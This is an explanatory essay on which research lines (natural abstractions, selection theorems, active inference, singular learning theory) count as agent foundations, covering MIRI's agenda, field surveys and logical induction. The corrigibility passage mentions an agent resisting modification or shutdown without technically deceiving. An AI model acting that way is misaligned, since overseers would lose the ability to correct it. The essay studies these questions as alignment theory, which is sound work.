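# Which research counts as agent foundations? Natural abstractions, selection theorems, active inference and singular learning theory

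## What "agent foundations" has meant, and how surveys divide the field

Agent foundations is a branch of theoretical research on artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers try to describe, mathematically where they can, what an agent is, how it should reason and choose, and what it would take for a very capable agent to do what people want. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which used it in the mid-2010s for its list of open problems. Other researchers have since extended the name to almost any theory of minds, learning or goals that might bear on AI safety, and they disagree about what it covers.

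Researchers disagree about whether four lines of research count as agent foundations. Those who study natural abstractions conjecture that very different minds looking at the same world will settle on many of the same high-level concepts, and they try to state when and why. Selection theorems describe what structure a system must have if evolution, training or some other process selected it for doing well across many environments. Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways for an organism to keep its predictions and sensations in agreement. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models such as neural networks through the geometry of their good solutions, and some safety researchers use it to follow how structure forms during training. Whether a line of research counts as agent foundations does not determine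 how good or fruitful it is.

The meaning of *agent* is contested. In philosophy, an agent in the broad sense is a being with the capacity to act. The standard account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, ties action to intention and explains intention by the mental states that cause it. Critics object partly because beings that cannot form intentions still seem capable of agency. Moss (2024), discussing the philosopher Samir Okasha's range of agency concepts, puts any source of action whose motive force is internal at one end, and activity that expresses a prior mental intention at the other. The "intelligent agent" of AI research falls somewhere between. The forum LessWrong, where much of the argument about agent foundations takes place, uses a more practical definition: agency means acting effectively on an environment to achieve one's goals, and the more agentic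 a being is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals.

Here, an agent is a system whose behaviour is well described as pursuing goals by choosing actions based on information. This definition is loose, and some of the disputed lines of research exist largely to replace it with an exact one. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, rather than a proxy that is easier to specify or measure.

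### MIRI's agenda of 2014

The name comes from a technical report by two MIRI researchers, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that testing will not be enough to establish that a smarter-than-human system is safe. In one of their examples, a genetic algorithm set to evolve an oscillator instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search run in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have found that solution. Because search in the real world can exploit whatever the designers left out of their model, Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of what problem a system is meant to solve before anyone relies on its good behaviour in tests.

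Soares and Fallenstein want a foundation for general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave chess in 1950. Shannon described the game as a search through a tree of moves with backtracking. The full tree is far too large for that search to be practical, but his description showed what a practical program would be approximating.

They sort their problems under three aims: agents that reliably pursue the goals they have, agents that tolerate mistakes by their makers, and a way of specifying goals worth pursuing. Most of the problems fall under reliability.

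**World-models.** In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from its environment, considers every computable environment that could have produced the bits, and gives simpler ones more weight. The predictor is outside the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to pose the corresponding problem for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it, including which environments the agent should consider, what counts as simple among them, and how to score the agent. They also raise a problem they call ontology identification. For example, an agent might be given the goal of making diamond, defined by its atomic structure, but model the world as a program simulating quantum physics. There must then be some way to identify the diamonds in that program.

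In textbook **decision theory**, an agent works out what would happen under each available action and takes the best one. But a deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so "what would happen" under the others has no obvious meaning. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of oneself. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, even though the two programs must make the same move. The agenda's goal is a theory of counterfactuals that accounts for such logical connections, including connections to a program that is only nearly the same or that runs the same algorithm in another programming language.

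**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone may know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine, for example, and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no physical reasoner does. The open problem is how a limited reasoner should assign probabilities to logical statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

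**Self-modifying agents.** An agent that rewrites itself, or builds a successor, must decide whether to trust something smarter than it is. It cannot check what the successor would do in every case, since if it could, the successor would not be smarter, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. The agenda's term for this is Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Results by Gödel, Kleene and Rosser show that a formal system becomes inconsistent if it relies on the natural argument for trust, which is that its successor reasons as it does and its own reasoning is sound.

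**Corrigibility.** A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. A toy version of the problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein expect that an agent penalized for deception would still resist modification, in ways that don't meet the technical definition of deception.

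**Value learning** is the problem of getting a system to learn what people care about. People cannot write all of it down, so the system would have to learn it from examples. If the examples are pictures of happy humans, the simplest rule that fits them may also accept animatronic figures with happy faces. The system needs to notice such ambiguities and ask about them.

Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems because they were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and hard to hand over safely to future AI systems. The problems do not add up to a definition of a subject, and Soares and Fallenstein did not offer them as one. They left out program verification, which they thought absolutely crucial for reliable software, mainly because an active community was already studying it. A topic's absence from the agenda is therefore weak evidence about whether it concerns agents, since enough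 people may already have been working on it.

The agenda also contains an early version of the dispute over what counts as agent foundations, and it concerns the agenda's own core topics. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as generic AI theory, and that a more intuitive list would have given more space to constraining AI systems and teaching them values. They reply that ordinary AI research may never produce the theory they want, because causal reasoning, though flawed, may be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system, and researchers would then not be forced to find anything better.

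### Embedded agency

Four years later, MIRI researchers restated the problems around a single difficulty. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controls and sees it only on the screen, and nothing in it can alter how he thinks. Demski and Garrabrant call him a dualistic agent. Much of the existing theory of rational choice describes him well, but it describes a robot in a physical environment much less well.

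*Embedded Agency (full-text version)* reduces the difference to four complications. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and consists of parts similar to those of its surroundings. These complications are connected. An agent can rebuild itself because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which undermines the idea that its outputs leave through one channel.

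Each complication suggests a subproblem. Decision theory keeps its old name. Embedded world-models covers logical uncertainty, the difficulty of modelling a world too big to fit in one's head, and the question of how high-level models of that world relate to low-level ones. Robust delegation covers every case in which an agent wants something more capable than itself to serve its goals. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) describes this as an unusual principal–agent problem, the economist's term for getting someone to act on one's behalf, and presents two older topics as instances of it. One is alignment, in which a human delegates to an AI system, and the other is the tiling agents problem, a version of the question about self-modification, in which an agent delegates to its future selves. Subsystem alignment, which is new, is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against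 each other.

### How the name came about, and how far it reaches

*Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced MIRI's report as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016, MIRI added a note with the title people now cite, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI explained that it was about to pursue a second agenda in parallel, on advanced machine learning systems, and wanted readers to be able to tell the two apart.

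In the discussion under a forum question, *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?*, a MIRI staff member later gave two reasons for the name. Some people, possibly including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had thought it better described the kind of alignment research MIRI was doing, and that research also had to be distinguished from the machine learning agenda of 2016. The second reason explains the new title but not the phrase's origin, because the phrase was already in public use by 2015. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) opened a discussion site of that name to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use. Its first articles dealt with decision theory, corrigibility and self-improvement.

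The same staff member thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name, since nobody should want the first very capable AI systems to be agents in every sense. The goal is to understand the components of agency, such as good reasoning, planning, self-modelling and optimisation, and researchers can study those without building an open-ended optimiser. The choice of name matters somewhat for the disputed lines of research. For instance, a theory of how a system comes to model its world fits better under foundations of agency than under foundations of agents.

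In its narrow sense, agent foundations means MIRI's original agenda and its continuation as embedded agency, but even this sense has unclear boundaries. Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a set of notes on terminology, observes that the original agenda used the phrase for all of MIRI's work, including corrigibility and value learning. Because MIRI put most of its effort into reliable agent design, however, some people may use the phrase only for decision theory, logical uncertainty and related topics. The MIRI comment falls between these two usages. It centres on reliable design but includes corrigibility and value learning when researchers approach them from that direction.

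The broad sense of "agent foundations" developed alongside the narrow one, and people soon confused the two. The person who posted the forum question first asked for alternative approaches to "agent foundations", at a time when MIRI was changing its strategy. They had to reword the question because some readers took the phrase to mean MIRI's research directions, when they meant any research that aims at a foundational understanding of agency. Some of the answers, which appear under the older wording, *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, resemble the lines of research now in dispute. One respondent proposed working out how neural networks function and aligning them on that basis, rather than developing new foundations from scratch. Another noted that work so far had started with highly idealised agents and tried to make them realistic, and suggested starting instead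 with models of viruses and cells and working up to more powerful optimisers. Whether these were alternatives within agent foundations or alternatives to it depends on which sense is used.

By 2023 some researchers who wanted to strengthen the field were using an even wider definition, which covered conceptual and formal work towards understanding the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They wanted it to extend well beyond the older MIRI style, which was rooted in decision theory and logic. Singular learning theory is the line of research whose status changes most between the forum questioner's broad sense and this later definition. As a theory of how neural networks learn, it is not obviously research on agency, so the broad sense might exclude it, but the later definition includes it because it is clearly research on the foundations of intelligent behaviour.

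### Where the maps put the four lines

No organization has the authority to decide what counts as agent foundations, but several surveys sort AI safety research into categories. The most thorough is a yearly index that began with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023). That review assigned each piece of work to exactly one conceptual cluster, but warned that the clusters overlapped substantially and asked readers to point out anyone it had misplaced.

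That first edition had no theory heading called agent foundations. Its theory division covered agency, corrigibility, ontology, cooperation and some ambitious end-to-end schemes. *Appendices to the live agendas* holds what the compilers cut from the main list, including a graveyard of ideas that seemed dead. Among these are logical inductors, which were MIRI's own answer to the problem of logical uncertainty and one of the most central products of the narrow agenda. The compilers also moved a "cool but neglected" neuroscience and biology approach to the appendices. Active inference has its roots in neuroscience, so a reader looking for it might have had to start in the appendices.

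In the following year's list, the agency heading became "understanding agency", described as figuring out what an agent is and how that might connect to causality. Natural abstractions appeared elsewhere in the theory division, under ontology identification. Developmental interpretability, which uses singular learning theory to study training, came under a heading for work on how models learn. The words "agent foundations" appeared in the title of one entry, for the group around the researcher Alex Altair. At his request, the compilers switched to the group's new name, Dovetail, to help people searching for it, not because of any judgment about whether his work counted as agent foundations.

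The 2025 edition of Shallow Review finally has an entry called agent foundations. Its *Theory* page defines the area as the attempt to clarify and formalise building blocks for plans to align a strong superintelligence, such as agency, optimisation strength, decision theory, abstractions and concepts. Natural abstractions nevertheless has its own entry on the same page, under ontology identification in the full list. This probably doesn't mean that the compilers place natural abstractions outside agent foundations, because tiling agents and corrigibility also have separate entries, and both clearly belong to MIRI's agenda. Ontology identification is itself one of the technical problems that Soares and Fallenstein set out in 2014. In effect, the compilers have split the old agenda across several headings and kept the old name for one of them.

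The contents of the entries support the same conclusion. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry lists a paper on factored space models with Scott Garrabrant as first author and a post by Abram Demski on condensation, a theory of concepts. Garrabrant and Demski together wrote *Embedded Agents*. The entry also lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper from academic machine learning. The compilers estimate the effort behind the whole entry at one to ten full-time researchers.

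Singular learning theory is further from the name "agent foundations". Shallow Review's entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists it as one example of the concepts researchers can use to read the traces that structures leave in a network as they form. The entry's stated hope is to predict when dangerous capabilities will emerge and to step in early. The compilers place the entry under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, and estimate that ten to fifty people work on the entry's topic. Some of the listed papers, such as *Programs as Singularities* by Daniel Murfet and William Troiani, are recognisably singular learning theory. Others study the training of language models, and their titles don't refer to the theory.

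The 2025 list has no entry for active inference or selection theorems, and neither name appears in the titles of the papers listed under natural abstractions or developmental interpretability. Selection theorems would fit quite well under "behavior alignment theory", which covers attempts to state and prove hypotheses about the properties that powerful systems will have. The closest entry to active inference, judging by the descriptions, is "human inductive biases", which covers work that connects deep learning systems with human brains and seeks a theory of learning for both.

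These placements are weak evidence about the boundary between two neighbouring theories. The compilers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material, and they spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, twice as long as the year before. The research company AE Studio complained that three of the titles listed under its own approach, though correctly linked, were not the titles of any real papers. These limitations matter little to a reader who only wants to find a group or a reading list.

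LessWrong readers also classify research by tagging posts. The site's *Agent Foundations* tag page is a stub with no definition, but each post under the tag has a relevance score. *Embedded Agency* scores 13. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, scores 4, the same as a post that works through a small tiling result. John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* also scores 4. It is about whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, which is close to the question behind selection theorems. None of the top fifteen posts has natural abstractions or singular learning theory in its title.

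| Research line | Place in the 2025 index (Shallow Review) | Among the top fifteen posts under the tag (LessWrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Own entry in theory, under ontology identification | No title names it |
| Selection theorems | No entry; closest by description is behavior alignment theory | One post on a closely related question |
| Active inference | No entry; closest by description is human inductive biases | One post |
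| Singular learning theory | Inside an entry on learning dynamics, under interpretability | No title names it |

The two maps are nearly opposite. The lines listed in the index are missing from the top posts under the tag, while each line the index omits has one post there. The scores are so small that a few readers could quickly change them, so the pattern is weak evidence, but it still makes it hard to treat either map as a record of what the field agrees on. Other surveys use a definition that would exclude all four lines. One 2025 taxonomy of technical safety research defines agent foundations as the theory of how intelligent agents should make decisions. Its examples include updateless decision theory, bounded rationality, embedded agency and Bayesian inference, and it groups agent foundations with formal verification and program synthesis.

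A reference survey can show that a body of work exists, roughly how many people do it, and which other work an informed outsider would group it with. It is a poor guide to which categories the work belongs to, because a survey that lists each item only once can't show that it belongs in two. A topic's absence from a survey is even harder to interpret. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Kulveit says that much of what the alignment community invented seems to be the same set of concepts that active inference already had, under different names. If he is right, searching for active inference by name will miss work where its ideas are present.

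The moderators of MIRI's forum, who had to decide which posts to close, came closest to writing a rule for what counts as agent foundations. *Welcome new contributors* states that MIRI helped build the site for its technical agenda "and related subjects". According to the exchange in *New forum for MIRI research*, the welcome post at first ruled out anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically. A reader objected that this might exclude the groundwork that comes before a formal theory and encourage people to add needless mathematical notation to their ideas. The replacement text allowed groundwork for self-modifying agents, abstract properties of goal systems, tractable theoretical or computational models, and anything else directly connected to MIRI's research mission.

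## Four tests for membership

The moderators of MIRI's forum could settle a hard case by referring to MIRI's mission. That doesn't work for research that began in neuroscience or statistics, so settling the dispute requires criteria that don't depend on one institute. Alex Altair, who leads the Dovetail group, gives a definition that contains four such criteria. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he describes agent foundations as a term that people in AI alignment use for formal foundations they mostly do not have yet. They hope for a mathematical account of what it means to be an agent, so they can work out how agents may act and how to build them safely.

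The definition contains a question (what an agent is), a method (mathematics), a purpose (building agents safely) and a group of people (those in AI alignment). MIRI's 2014 agenda combined all four, but the disputed lines of research have only some of them, so each has to be tried separately as a test of membership.

| Test | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The leading question is what agents are and how they work | The leading question concerns one component of agency, or a wider class of systems that includes agents | Agents appear only as an example or an application |
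| Rigor | Researchers state definitions and prove their central claims from them | There are theorems, but the central claims also rest on informal steps or experiments | The central claims are informal or purely empirical |
| Relevance | Someone has used a result on an alignment problem, or shown in detail how to | Researchers describe a route from their results to an alignment problem, but nobody has followed it to the end | The only connection is the researchers' motive |
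| Community | People, venues and motives all come from the group that founded the field | One or two of the three do | None of them does |

### The question test

Nora Ammann, a researcher who wants to strengthen agent foundations, argues for defining the field by its leading questions. She wants those questions to be fairly narrow, and the field's methods, background knowledge and assumptions to be broad. Agency is messy, she says, so any theory of it leaves out a great deal, and nobody knows in advance which omissions are safe. Approaches that leave out different things can correct each other if they share a target and their researchers talk to each other. If she is right, the field needs several methods, so a shared method is a poor basis for defining it.

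The LessWrong tag page now takes a similar approach. The version last edited in September 2026 briefly describes the field as an attempt to resolve "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents", meaning minds that try to bring about what they want. Its list of confusions comes mostly from *Embedded Agency*, and it does not require any particular method.

A paper's introduction is weak evidence for this test, since almost anyone who works on learning or control can mention agents in the first paragraph. The results the researchers hope to prove are more informative. If those results would show which systems are agents, or how an agent must be built, the answer is yes. If they would be results about prediction in general that also hold for agents, the answer is at most partly.

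The question has several versions. Altair notes in his agenda that some researchers ask what an ideal agent should do, some ask which systems count as agents, and others ask how to design safe or limited agents. All of this work counts as agent foundations, and so does some research on things that are plainly not agents. Altair's examples include a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, and an ideal gas at equilibrium. He uses them to find a definition of optimisation, the steering of a system into a smaller set of its possible states, and to see how agents differ from other systems that might fit that definition.

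A more serious objection is that "agent" may be the wrong central concept. One researcher has proposed renaming agent foundations "Foundations of Intelligent Systems", partly because the most powerful AI systems do not fit the concept of an agent cleanly. On this view, the systems that transform the world may be simulators, which can imitate many characters without being any of them, or collections of separate services. A theory that assumes agents would then be of limited use for understanding these systems. The researcher also thinks that cognition can largely be separated from will, and would prefer AI to amplify human thinking rather than act on its own.

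The preference for AI that doesn't act on its own is a weak reason to study something other than agents. Someone who wants to avoid building agents still has to recognise one, and a theory of agents would help with that. The claim about current systems is a better reason, although it is less persuasive now that developers build AI systems to carry out long tasks by themselves. It still has some force because a system may pursue a goal throughout a task while its underlying network has no lasting goals.

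The new name would also cover much more research. The proposal includes embedded agency and MIRI's older research on reliable agent design, but also ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and other scientific work on deep learning. A test that broad would exclude very little theoretical research on AI.

Others have doubted the concept without proposing a new name. In a discussion on LessWrong, Mateusz Bagiński suggested that the theory needed to understand agents might be about something broader, such as adaptivity or powerful optimisation, or might dissolve the ordinary notion of agency. Another commenter, Kaarel, thought that asking for a "theory of agents" already assumes a wrong answer. He thinks a rich study of thinking already exists, including Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability, and he expects it to keep branching rather than end in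 one final theory. Richard Ngo endorsed Kaarel's picture but would call the field "the study of intelligent agency", with game theory as a central example.

These doubts are a reason to apply the test loosely. If nobody is sure that agency is the right concept, research that might replace it deserves a "partly" rather than a "no".

### The rigor test

The moderators of MIRI's forum briefly applied a version of the rigor test when they ruled out anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. Altair's research practice is close to this test. His agenda is to clarify a concept, define it formally, check the definition against key examples and prove theorems. He uses proofs to understand how systems behave, and doesn't expect to prove that any AI system is safe.

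In his August 2025 LessWrong post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair explains why this method is hard to classify. A scientist looks for a theory that explains observations and predicts new ones, while a mathematician derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair studies something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical, and he writes that he has never once thought his next step should be an experiment.

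He gives several reasons. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he expects them to be fatally dangerous by default, so building one to learn from it wouldn't be worthwhile. He says existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. He also thinks that agency, like computation, does not depend on what a system is made of, and that researchers have already seen enough agents in ordinary life but do not yet understand the information they have.

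Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. People invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built machines that could run them, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair grants that Archimedes could not have done this, because forming the right concepts takes some experience with computing machines. He thinks researchers today have comparable experience with agents.

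The longest reply came from an anonymous commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. They argued that for every mathematical model that predicts how a complex system behaves, a great many similar-looking models do not, and that only testing them against the real world can show which ones work. They added that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly.

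The same commenter pointed out that researchers can already study two kinds of partly agent-like system, humans and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about future systems, which may be just as disorderly inside. They also said that we need data to find out how well the systems we want to align can be described as agents.

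The commenter aysja replied that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking rather than experiment, and cited Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity and Turing machines. Most experiments are forgotten too, so the selection effect applies to both kinds of research, and a low success rate may be acceptable if the successes are large enough. The anonymous commenter answered that those theories succeeded because scientists then checked them against experiments and discarded some ideas.

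This answer is fair about Einstein. It is weaker against the example of Turing, whose definition of computation did not need an experiment to confirm it. But Altair had claimed that Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers, and two other commenters corrected the history. As they understood it, Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and his practical work on machines came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version.

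The correction makes Turing a less useful precedent. His case still shows that someone can find a powerful concept without running experiments, but no longer that a group can deliberately find the concept a future technology will need, which is what agent foundations researchers are trying to do.

Altair's position also became more moderate during the exchange. By "experiments" he had meant something like training neural networks, not all contact with reality, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out concrete ways to apply it. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Bagiński found the comparison with computing persuasive but still thought the theory of agents might resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers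 can prove some things but have to observe or simulate others.

Much of the argument comes from using "rigor" for three different things.

- **Proved theorems.** The conclusions follow from the assumptions, and anyone with the training can check that they do.
- **Agreed definitions.** Researchers accept that the formal object captures what they meant by "agent" or "optimisation". Altair says this is still missing, since they are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.
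- **A checked link to the world.** Someone has shown that the definitions fit real systems well enough for the theorems to apply to them. This is what the anonymous commenter wanted.

A line of research can have any one of these without the others. Agreed definitions are the hardest to judge, because agreement comes in degrees and depends on whose agreement counts. Alex Altair describes a related difficulty in a dialogue with Elizabeth about how chaos theory became a field. He says one could call a paradigm a set of methods that people generally agree will solve problems, but he is unsure what having a paradigm would mean for a subject closer to mathematics than to science.

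The evidence for the rigor test in the table is whether the papers define their terms explicitly and prove their central claims, not just related results. A checked link between the theory and real systems is better treated as evidence about relevance, because a theorem about an imaginary system can be proved and still not help anyone align a real one.

### The relevance test

Altair wrote in a 2023 comment that agent foundations is tied to alignment by history and motivation but not technically, and he compared it with climate science. The point of the comparison may be that many people study the climate because they worry about global warming, but a model of ocean currents describes the currents and would be just as accurate if nobody worried. Similarly, a theorem about agents need not mention alignment, even if the person who proved it entered the field only because of AI risk.

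The comparison with climate science can also support a closer tie between agent foundations and alignment. Governments use climate science to estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, and they need those estimates regardless of why the scientists entered the field. If agent foundations produced something similar for AI, such as a way to tell whether a trained system contains an optimiser, the tie to alignment would be technical. Altair's agenda includes this detection problem. He chooses problems that his methods could plausibly solve and whose solutions could plausibly reduce the risk from AI.

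Ammann worries that researchers might become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and never connect them to AI risk. Some ways of asking about agency are more useful for alignment than others, so she thinks the alignment problem has to guide the choice of questions from the beginning. In her view, relevance depends partly on that choice. She would also like agent foundations to have close contact with applied research, including interpretability and the testing of AI models.

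The anonymous commenter on LessWrong asked why anyone in AI safety should fund the field if it is a pleasant branch of near-mathematics. Altair answered that his entire goal is to reduce the risk from AI, and that he means to apply his research. The commenter believed him but said the post still hadn't made clear how the research connects to that goal. Sincere motives are common in this field and don't distinguish one line of research from another. To pass the relevance test, a line needs a specific alignment problem and an account of how one of its results would help solve it.

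It is less clear how soon to expect such an account. In the comments on Altair's agenda, one reader asked how anyone would know whether this kind of research was making progress. Another feared that pressure for quick feedback would push people towards whatever is easy to measure, and noted that Einstein was puzzling over light at sixteen but had no finished idea until about ten years later. That is a reason to be patient with a new line of research, but the line still shouldn't get a "yes" until it has produced such an account.

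Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter experiments can't reach. He thought the field reasons about idealised superintelligent systems and asked for testable predictions about current or near-future ones. Altair called this a misconception, saying he is trying to understand agency in general and wants a theory that can make such predictions.

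Cole Wyeth offered a prediction he had made, that large language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well from the examples in their prompt, without extra training. He said that they apparently do. He called the connection "very loose" and attributed the prediction to an intuition about "agent foundations" or at least "learning foundations". It is a real prediction, but it concerns only one component of agency, the ability to predict, and the mathematics behind it is much older than MIRI's agenda.

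Altair's reply to Showell is hard to reconcile with his statement in the post that existing models do not show the phenomenon. By 2026, AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision, choosing their own steps and changing course when something fails. They are therefore agents in the ordinary loose sense. If that is the phenomenon he meant, the statement is no longer true, and it was already doubtful in 2025. If he meant agents so powerful that they are fatally dangerous by default, the statement may still be true, but it does not justify ignoring the weaker agents that exist. A theory meant to make predictions about current systems can be tested on them.

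His other reason for avoiding experiments is that researchers are confused in a way that more observation won't fix. That reason doesn't depend on what AI systems can do, and he might be right. But the anonymous commenter's question about how well the concept of an agent describes real systems is now easier to investigate and more pressing. Under the relevance test, a line of research meant to describe agents in general should by now yield some conclusions about these systems, and it counts against the research if it can't.

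### The community test

The community test covers people, venues and motives. The people are those who trained the researchers, those who employ them and those they thank in their papers. The venues include LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum and the workshops around MIRI. The evidence for motives is what researchers say about why they took up the problem, and in this community they usually say they fear an AI catastrophe.

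None of the people quoted here defends the test as a definition, but they use it in practice. Altair, for example, begins his own definition with "people in AI alignment". His 2023 view also leads to the test. If only history and motivation tie agent foundations to alignment, then the tie is between people, and what looked like relevance is a fact about the community.

Testing membership by people and venues predicts fairly well what people will call agent foundations, because they pick up the phrase from each other, but it doesn't explain why they should use it that way. To know whose people and venues count, one must already know which group founded the field. One can identify that group only by its research, so some other test must have picked out the research first. The test also gives odd results. A theorem would count if its discoverer posted it on LessWrong, but not if a statistician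 had published the same theorem first. Shannon and Solomonoff, whose work MIRI took as a model, would be outsiders.

The test is also a problem for anyone who wants the field to grow. Some of its members hope to recruit senior academics from areas such as complexity science and information theory, who would bring expertise that the founding group lacks. If membership depended on coming from that group, these recruits would not count.

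### Trying the tests on logical induction

A sensible test should include research that everyone agrees belongs, such as logical induction, MIRI's answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market. Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day *n* the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each share and will buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

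A trader is a rule for responding to each day's prices. Its holdings have a possible value for every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the list so far. The trader exploits the market if this possible value grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit it. Roughly, a trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

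The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into a single trading firm, giving each a limited budget and a small weight. Every day, the algorithm finds prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. The firm can't exploit these prices, and they prove that it could if any one trader could, so no trader can exploit them.

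Many other properties follow from the same criterion. The price of each statement must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. If some efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the reasoner learns to give the *n*th one a probability close to 1 by day *n*, often long before the prover reaches it. If there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. For statements that are each true exactly when the reasoner's own probability for them is below some number *p*, its probabilities converge to *p*.

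Logical induction partly passes the **question** test. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, and it takes no actions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists among its drawbacks that it is not a decision-making algorithm and does not choose what to think about. The paper presents it as a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves. Logical induction is therefore about one component of agency. Since it is an undisputed member of agent foundations, passing this test only partly can't be enough to exclude a line of research.

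"Logical Induction" passes the test of **rigor**. Its central claims are theorems, and its definition is unusually well justified. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected twelve properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. The paper still claims only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

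Logical induction has no checked link to the world, and one would be hard to supply. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no computable bound on how long a logical inductor may take to become confident of a theorem. No finite record of a system's probabilities could therefore show that the system isn't a logical inductor. If the rigor test required a checked link, logical induction would fail it, despite being one of the field's best results.

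Logical induction partly passes the test of **relevance**. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a route to safer AI. They think scientists will find it easier to design reliable systems if they can relate practical approximations to an ideal algorithm known to behave well. But they also call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they do not apply it to a working AI system. The surveyors who put logical inductors in their graveyard of ideas in 2023 did not seem to expect much further use of them either.

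The paper passes the **community** test. All five authors gave MIRI as their affiliation, and in the acknowledgements they thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and people who attended MIRI's summer programme. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded the research.

An undisputed member therefore clearly passes two tests and partly passes the other two, and it would be unreasonable to ask more of the disputed lines of research. But a single member can only show whether a test is too strict. An example from outside the field can help show whether a test is too lenient. One such example is program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein left out of MIRI's agenda. It is full of proofs and helps make software reliable, so it does well on rigor and has a good claim to relevance. It fails the question test because the programs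 it deals with need not be agents. It also fails the community test, which was closer to MIRI's actual reason for leaving it out.

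## Natural abstractions

MIRI's 2014 agenda described an agent that has to find diamonds inside a program simulating quantum physics. People solve a similar problem without noticing. Physics describes the world in terms of particles, yet people see trees, gears and gases, and they agree on these concepts well enough to talk about them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks they agree largely because of how the world is structured. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that small high-level summaries capture most of what anyone can usefully predict about the world, and that many different minds, including nonhuman ones, learn to use the same summaries. If he is right, a capable AI system will probably have something close to the concept of a diamond, and people can look for it inside the system.

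### The separate claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, found that people sometimes conflated two claims when discussing the natural abstraction hypothesis. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system. Someone could accept the universality hypothesis but reject this mathematical account of abstractions.

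*Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates redundancy with Wentworth's usual example, a turning gear. You can work out how fast the gear is turning by measuring one small patch of the metal, and then use that speed to predict how every other patch moves. You can't work out the velocity of a single atom from measurements of distant patches.

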